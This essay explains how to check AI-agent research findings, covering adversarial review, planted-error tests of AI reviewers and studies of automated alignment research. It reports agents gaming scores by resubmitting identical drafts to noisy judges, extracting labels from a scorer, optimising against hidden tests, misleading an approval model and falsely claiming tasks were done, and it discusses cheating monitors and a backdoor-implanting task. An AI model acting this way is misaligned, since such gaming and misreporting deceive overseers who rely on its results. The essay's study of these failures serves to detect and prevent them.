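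A stricter threshold reduces false findings but misses more real effects. At the 0.5% level, the same tests would give about 25 true findings and 5 false ones. Retesting the original 88 findings on held-out data, again with 80% power at the 5% level, would keep more of the real effects, leaving 32 true findings and about 2 false ones.

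## Having a second reader try to refute the findings

The checks described so far only help if someone applies them, and the agent that wrote the analysis is a poor choice. Many of the agents that Fei and colleagues tested described a serious flaw when they reviewed their own work, then left it in the report. *Adversarial review* gives the job to a second person or model, whose task is to refute the findings. A team could set it up like this:

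1. Start the reviewer in a fresh session that contains the report and the original request, but not the author's reasoning.
2. Give it the run record, and require it to rerun the code behind each main finding.
3. Ask for evidence with every objection, such as a line of code, a log entry or a recalculated number.
4. Hold back each finding until the author has either disproved the objection or changed the claim.
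5. Have someone other than the author and the reviewer decide whether the answer is good enough.

*CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate-analysis system with a similar procedure. The working agent submits its method, complete code, figures and basic run statistics, such as minimum and maximum values. The system accepts a result only if a panel of reviewing models passes it, but the working agent may reject a criticism that the run statistics contradict.

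Sometimes nobody can settle an objection, perhaps because a file is missing. *FactReview* (2026), a system that runs code to check the claims in papers, returns "Inconclusive" when the evidence is insufficient. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes an auditor that checks agent-written papers and gives separate verdicts for a mismatch, a failed reproduction and a blocked check. A finding with any of these verdicts should not count as confirmed.

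### Why the reviewer needs the run record

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and post hoc selection. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are out of date, but the study is still useful for what it shows about reviewing.

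Post hoc selection was the clearest fault. Both systems run several experiments and score them to decide which to build on or report. The score should not depend on the test results, because test data should be held out and used once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test results, so the experiment that had done best in training now had the worst test result, and vice versa.

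The systems' choices changed, so they were using the test results. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training results in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the swap. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. When an experiment is chosen for its test results, part of its test score is probably due to luck, much like variant H's lead in honesty.

Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated, and their papers did not always disclose this. In one setting, deliberately wrong labels limited the achievable accuracy to about 80%, yet The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics.

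Luo and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects from the two systems, half of which contained the fault in question. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For post hoc selection, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while the false alarm rate barely changed (25% to 27%). If an agent runs twenty experiments and reports one, the paper can look the same as if it had run only one, but the logs list the other nineteen.

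Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, auditing 100 projects would produce about 8 correct flags and 27 false ones. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and these may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

More recent auditors did much better on a narrower question. In *ReproBridge* (2026), Codex and Claude checked agents' attempts to reproduce published machine-learning results. Human reviewers judged 39 of 818 outcomes invalid. Codex caught 31 of these and Claude caught 24. Each wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

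A run record can be too long for anyone to read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a research run of almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents working for the main one. Their software uses models to label the stages of a run and links each label to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer can go directly to the relevant passage. They warn that agreement between the labelling models does not show that the labels are correct.

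### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Researchers measure what AI reviewers miss by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers report. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Litvak planted 100 in psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Nguyen, Hao and colleagues covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). The table shows the best single system in each test.

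| Test | Papers | Best reviewer | Errors found | Objections judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% | 13% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | GPT-5.5 running OpenAIReview | 72% | Not measured |

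Even the best reviewers missed between a fifth and a third of the errors. These systems are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may miss fewer. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false objections on copies of the papers without planted errors. They developed Skepthical and used its mathematics module to judge all the reviewers' mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical.

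Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when they gave it detailed instructions. It could run code in both cases, but it wrote no checking scripts after the short request and 21 after the detailed one. It had access to the cited papers but never opened one. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. A team should therefore require each check it wants, because a reviewer might not use a tool it has access to.

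The tests provide little evidence about vacuous findings. Zubeldia and colleagues left out problems of significance, missing controls and interpretation because these rarely have a clear right answer. Nguyen and colleagues did plant faults such as reversed causality and p-hacking, and their best system caught 85% of the errors in that category. It caught only 47% of small mathematical errors, such as a changed sign.

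Omissions were the hardest to catch. In Litvak's test, seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. Litvak had removed the preregistration details from one paper, along with the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. No reviewer asked whether there were unreported measures, although that question is central to post hoc selection. The reviewers in all three tests saw the paper but not the analysis behind it. A run record would have allowed them to compare what the researchers ran with what the paper reported.

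### Noticing a fault without acting on it

A model can recognise a bad statistic and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, the dissenting source gave an impossible statistic. One was a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a rate near 50%, the correct width would be about four points.

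When the models were asked to review that claim by itself, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time. In one example, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the dissenter put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but settled on 52% to 55%, more than four fifths of the way to the dissenter's figure.

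Pradhan and Goley measured this reliance as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources),

which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the dissenter. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised the dissenter's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

They then gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical checks. They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because it also reduced trust in valid statistics, but the results differed between models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones. Three weaker models relied on the impossible statistics about as much as before or more. So a checklist can help a stronger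 model, but it is safer to have the reviewer check each statistic separately before anyone combines them into a conclusion.

The models also often missed some flaws. In the marketing scenario, the impossible statistic was a p-value too small for the test that supposedly produced it. No model identified this flaw more than 23% of the time, even when it saw the claim alone.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) describes the CRUX *shadow evaluations*, a larger-scale case in which a fault was detected but not acted on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.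 They rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a change in a model's input data makes its predictions worse. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts, mostly on artificial changes to the data, are far too little evidence for such a general claim.

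The agent's own AI reviewer had raised the same objection, writing in its final review that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The reviewer saw only the finished paper, but many of its objections matched those of the human experts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review across the two projects. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the weak experiments. The reviews also mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

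The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had no answer. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had many of the same problems. Because both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

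A firm requirement to check work can help, at least with simple facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check the helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

A finding should be held back until someone resolves the second reader's objection to it. If the objection is that the experiment can't support the conclusion, adding a caveat about small samples doesn't resolve it. The author has to strengthen the experiment or remove the conclusion.

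Reviewers can also notice errors and not report them. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that recorded some planted errors in its log but left them out of its final review. The team should therefore ask for a complete list of objections, ranked by how much each would weaken the main findings.

### False alarms

A model whose task is to find faults will usually report some. In the experiment by Pradhan and Goley, all six models criticised every valid claim they reviewed in isolation. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in ten papers but made 512 comments in total. Some of the other comments may have been correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but someone would have to check them all.

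Nguyen and colleagues also made their reviewer available to the public. Of the 283 comments that users voted down, a judge model classed 39% as false alarms, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures don't give the overall rate of false alarms.

False alarms waste time and can lead an author to abandon a sound finding. In the experiment by Balani and Panda described earlier, a model that had to be as critical as possible nearly always drew the wrong conclusion about a clear effect.

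Requiring reviewers to give evidence for their objections makes bad ones easier to dismiss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers support each criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources, and allowed at most five criticisms per paper. One reviewer quoted a line of code that could fail and reported that it had failed in a small test. Across 82 papers, 45 scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms higher overall than those of the best human reviewer (60% against 48% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence). But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer did.

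A second reviewer can also check the first one's objections. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a set-up for software in which the author, a reviewer and a critic of the reviewer must all agree before work continues. The critic gets the same information as the reviewer, so it can judge whether an objection is sound.

### Blind spots shared by author and reviewer

A fresh session keeps the reviewer from seeing the author's justifications, but it does not change what the model knows or tends to overlook. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of software-related work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, and found that the same model's reviews were not significantly better in a fresh session than in the original one.

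Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 43% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling all eleven systems raised the number found from 71 to 93. Together the systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Pooling therefore makes most sense for a few important findings, where someone can merge and check the objections.

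AI reviewers are also less independent of one another than human reviewers are. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans. Those figures cover only the problems reviewers noticed, but the seven deletions in Litvak's test show that every system can miss the same thing.

According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Human reviewers are therefore most useful for checking interpretation and context. They should at least judge whether an effect is large enough to matter and whether the conclusion answers the original question.

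### Authors who learn to satisfy the reviewer

An author that revises until a reviewer approves may improve the wording more than the analysis. *Review Arcade* (2026) treats this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers can score a paper higher after a model rewrites it once, even with no hidden instructions or tailoring to the reviewer.

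An author can also favour a lenient reviewer. The two agents in the CRUX evaluations consulted several outside review tools, and one of the tools recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The team should choose the reviewers, limit the number of rounds and keep every review. A new reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier reviews should make the last check. This reviewer should compare the final claims with the run record, because better wording can't change the results stored there.

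### A review of the ten-variant summary

The table shows what a reviewer might write about the four findings from the ten-variant experiment, and what happens to each claim. The correlation without refusals is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Claim | Objection | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Variant C cuts sycophancy from 30% to 21% | One training run can't show what the recipe did | Five retrainings of the baseline scored from 24% to 36% | Author removes "cuts" and calls the result inconclusive |
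| (a) C's rate is 21% | The count may leave out replies that timed out | The file has 200 replies from C, 42 of them labelled sycophantic | Reviewer withdraws the objection |
| (b) Variant H is the most honest | The author picked the highest of ten scores | Ten variants no better than the baseline would produce a lead this large about 21% of the time | Author removes the claim until a test on new prompts |
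| (c) Refusals and helpfulness correlate at −0.9 | The scorer gives every refusal a zero | Without refusals, the correlation is −0.1 | Author removes the finding |
| (d) Variant F's replies are 1.5 tokens longer | The effect is too small to matter | The 90% interval is 0.7 to 2.3 tokens, and the team's threshold is 20 | Author reports no difference that matters |
| The summary as a whole | It does not give the number of comparisons | The logs show 60 comparisons overall and another 240 within topics | Author adds the total |

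The author could have answered the first objection by adding "results may vary between training runs" while still writing that C "cuts" sycophancy. The person deciding should reject that answer, because the unsupported claim would still be there. After the changes, the summary might read:

> We compared ten variants with the baseline on six measures, overall and within four topics. None of the 300 differences was significant after we corrected for the number of comparisons. Variant C was less sycophantic than the baseline (21% against 30%), but retraining the baseline alone produced rates up to 12 points apart, so the result is inconclusive. Variant H had the highest honesty score, and we will test it again on 2,000 new prompts. In a separate set of logs, we found no meaningful difference in length between variant F's replies and the baseline's.

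The new reviewer then has to check this version too, since it contains new claims, such as the total of 300 comparisons.

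## What this means for alignment research done by AI agents

The ten-variant experiment is a small piece of *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems safe and get them to do what people intend. Agents now do some of this research with little supervision. A misleading finding matters more here than in a website test, because it might lead a company to release an unsafe system.

### How much the labs delegate

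In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an update on how its researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone.

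According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

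Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on models to grade models. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's 26% figure. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. None of these figures covers alignment research separately or measures how often the agents' findings are correct.

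### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

People may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

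The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and a student with correct labels scores 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

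Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they were, because they could invent new methods while the humans tuned old ones, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, including by recovering correct labels from the scorer. The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and a cap on submissions stopped them only when it was set at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

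Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97 score. The best method also worked on checking mathematics and code. A second method relied on the student's initial guesses. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much weaker. Wen and colleagues tried another method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to extract a useful signal from the model and that the method may be sound, but they haven't shown this.

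On mathematics and code, some agents found regularities in the data that revealed the right labels without the teacher. Methods built on these regularities also did well on the harder held-out questions, because those questions had the same regularities. Testing on held-out data helps rule out results due to chance, but it doesn't expose a flaw that the held-out data share with the original data.

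### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested its methods more thoroughly. It gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure, such as deception, sycophancy or leaking private information. The agents had to devise a training method that reduced the failure in a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) after about 30 minutes of training.

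The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. For example, going from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and making no progress on another.

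The design included several checks from earlier sections. Each agent had to describe its method before training and could not change the description once results came in. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the replies. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Their gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

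This is good evidence that the methods had a real effect. But Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the Petri audits and judged them, so an error that Claude models tend to miss could have gone undetected at every stage.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the humans could not see results and revise their ideas, which might have helped on the three failures where no human idea both passed a check on general ability and scored above zero. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so it is subject to the winner's curse. Yueh-Han and colleagues accept both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

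In an experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising the audit score itself, so the audit was not an independent test.

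After the main runs, a monitor built on Claude models searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had re-run the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents had imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the model that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the study reports none of them.

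### Resubmitting until the score is lucky

Re-running for luck was rare in that study, but it came to dominate one of three other automated runs in 2026. In each of those three runs, four to six Claude agents submitted work to a shared leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours.

In one run, agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed opinions from Claude. A judge model scored the drafts, and the agents soon noticed that its scores were noisy. They began resubmitting the same text, waiting for a high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to do proper research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. The same thing happened in a repeat with a different Claude model. The request may have contributed to this behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance.

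Resubmission exploits the winner's curse. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected maximum of n scores is approximately

true score + Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)) × standard deviation,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations above the mean. For 100 identical submissions, the share is 99.625/100.25, or about 99.4%, which gives 2.5 standard deviations. Suppose a draft deserves 70 points and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 4. The best of 100 submissions should then score about 80, although nobody has changed a word. An honest agent whose new draft deserves 75 would usually lose to it.

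The team can remove most of this reward by scoring each leading entry nine more times and ranking the entries by the average of the new scores. The standard deviation of that average is only 4/√9 ≈ 1.3 points, if the judge's errors are independent.

In another run, the agents had to teach a model new combinations of concepts. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed focused. But the transcripts showed that one had submitted more than ten near-copies to exploit noise, and another had begun to optimise directly against the hidden test. This behaviour did not ruin the result, but it could not be detected from the rising score.

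In the most successful run, agents had to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. The test was so easy that they reached the maximum score almost at once. They then built harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat went much the same way. The researchers think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because there was no score left to improve. That is plausible, but one task and one repeat can't establish it. Agents that choose their own tests could also choose ones that make their results look better than they are.

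### The argument that careful review is not enough

All these studies gave the agents a number to improve. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argued that the most important parts of alignment research have no such number. The argument assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything:

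1. Before a company releases a new system, it needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the system secretly pursues goals of its own. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Making this estimate involves *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criterion of success, and people are systematically bad at judging some of them.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
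4. Similar agents will make similar errors, so many agreeing studies may add up to less than they seem to.
5. A company can't safely find out that the assessment was wrong by releasing the system and waiting.

If all five hold, a large body of research could pass careful review and still lead a company to release a dangerous system.

The point about fuzzy tasks is persuasive, and Anthropic's own work illustrates it. Calculating the performance gap recovered is a crisp task, with a right answer that anyone can check, but deciding what a score of 0.97 on two small Qwen models implies for supervising a system smarter than its makers is a fuzzy one. The failed trial on Sonnet 4.0 suggests caution in drawing that inference.

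There is less evidence that agents' errors will escape reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the convincing ones. They add that agents make mistakes no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished 29% of the time. Those results show that agents make errors, but not that reviewers miss them, because researchers caught those cases. Wen and colleagues say that, for now, they can understand and verify their agents' methods in far less time than it would take to invent them. They expect that to change if people train agents only on outcomes.

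In most science, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but safety assessments lack this feedback loop. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, according to The Rundown AI. A mistake in a proof harms nobody before a reader finds it. Companies can still learn from the failures of today's models in a similar way, so the fifth premise mainly concerns future systems whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

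### How one flaw defeats ten studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. They give no numbers, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe. A safe system passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study 30% of the time. If the studies err independently, an unsafe system passes all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. After ten passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is

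0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 680,000.

Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case even an unsafe system passes every study. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, which is almost exactly 0.1, and the result becomes

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 41.

| Studies, all passed | Chance the system is unsafe, independent errors | Chance the system is unsafe, possible shared flaw |
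|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. A single extra study that doesn't depend on the theory, but is otherwise no better than the rest, would reduce the 2.4% to about 0.7%. A team with a limited budget should therefore pay for a different kind of evidence before it pays for more agents to repeat the same kind, although it is hard to know which assumptions the studies share.

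Agents tend to converge on the same ideas. In the study by Yueh-Han and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, following one 2023 paper. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few ideas. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and improved scores, so a team can force some variety. Different directions don't help with assumptions that come from the model all the agents run on.

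### What an objective score can settle

Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already automate research on problems with an objective score. Yueh-Han and colleagues make a similar case for well-characterised failures, and argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible human judge, decides whether a fix works. The ten successes on a hidden benchmark support them. Agents also produce candidate methods cheaply, and even one with an inflated score can be useful if someone then tests it properly.

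This is compatible with most of what Bowkis and colleagues say, since they expect agents to do well on crisp tasks. The disagreement is about how much of alignment research is crisp. In both Anthropic studies, people built the benchmarks, decided what counted as cheating and judged what the results meant. Wen and colleagues say that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help train agents for problems that nobody can score, but it is hard to check whether a method found on scored problems would transfer to those.

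Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes two ways to evaluate an output. People can evaluate it directly, for example by checking each step of a proof, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, as most of us do when we trust a calculator without redoing the sum. Carlsmith expects experiments to be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, which often can't be settled by an experiment or a formal proof.

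A team can evaluate the output of an agent's analysis by rerunning the code, and can evaluate the agent's process by giving it shuffled data and counting its false findings. A team that can't follow the agent's argument has to rely more on evaluating the process. It then needs evidence that an agent that does well on problems with known answers also does well on problems whose answers are unknown.

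Reading only the finished paper is a poor way to catch vacuous or misleading findings. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set (EconoTimes, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, 2026).

### Checking a claim that nothing is wrong

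The earlier checks apply with little change to claims of improvement, such as "this method reduces sycophancy". The team still needs retrained baselines, fresh test data, a count of the attempts and someone to read the run record. But many safety claims are about the absence of a problem, for example that the model doesn't deceive users or that the new training did no harm. For these claims, the dangerous mistake is missing a real effect, and some of the usual safeguards make that mistake more likely.

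Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide real harms. Suppose a variant raises the share of harmful replies from 21% to 30%, and the team tests 200 prompts per model. A single comparison at the 5% level would detect the increase about 55% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons, that falls to about 10%. Because the correction makes harm so much harder to detect, a finding of "no significant harms after correction" is weak evidence of safety.

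The check on general ability in the ten-failure study had a similar weakness. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Yueh-Han and colleagues explain that this misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All the reported methods passed, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The cases were not fully independent because some shared an untrained model, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

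Comparing two intervals is also less sensitive than testing the difference directly. With 200 prompts and scores of around 70%, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 13 points, while a direct test would detect a gap of about nine. An equivalence test with a limit of perhaps three points would be better still, but it would need far more than 200 prompts.

A claim that an effect is absent also depends on whether the detector works. A *positive control*, which complements the null comparison, tests the detector on a case where the effect is known to exist. The agent in the CRUX evaluations that declared a detector impossible after a few failed attempts had the same gap in its reasoning, since those attempts might have failed for other reasons.

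Yueh-Han and colleagues describe their cheating monitor in detail but report no test of it on planted cheating, so its detection rate is unknown. If it catches nearly all cheating, the true number of cases is close to 39 in 1,601. If it catches half, the number is about 78, and if it catches a tenth, about 390. The finding that no reported method involved cheating also depends on the detection rate. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

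Suppose a monitor reads 500 conversations with variant C in the ten-variant experiment and finds no deception. If the monitor never misses deception, the data rule out a deception rate above about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. To measure how often it misses deception, the team could train another copy of the model to deceive users, collect 50 conversations in which people have confirmed the deception, and mix them with ordinary ones. If the monitor catches 20 of the 50, its detection rate is about 40%, and the limit for variant C rises to 0.6%/0.4 = 1.5%. With only 50 cases, the detection rate could be as low as 26%, which would raise the limit to about 2.3%.

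The planted cases have to resemble the behaviour that worries the team, since a monitor that catches every crude lie may still miss a subtle one. Past incidents make good material because nobody designed them to be found. For instance, the team could give a monitor the transcripts in which agents cherry-picked seeds or resubmitted identical work, with the researchers' comments removed.

The same test can cover a whole review process. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. The share of errors that the second team misses would directly estimate the miss rate that now has to be assumed in the argument about careful review, at least for the kinds of errors the first team thought to plant.
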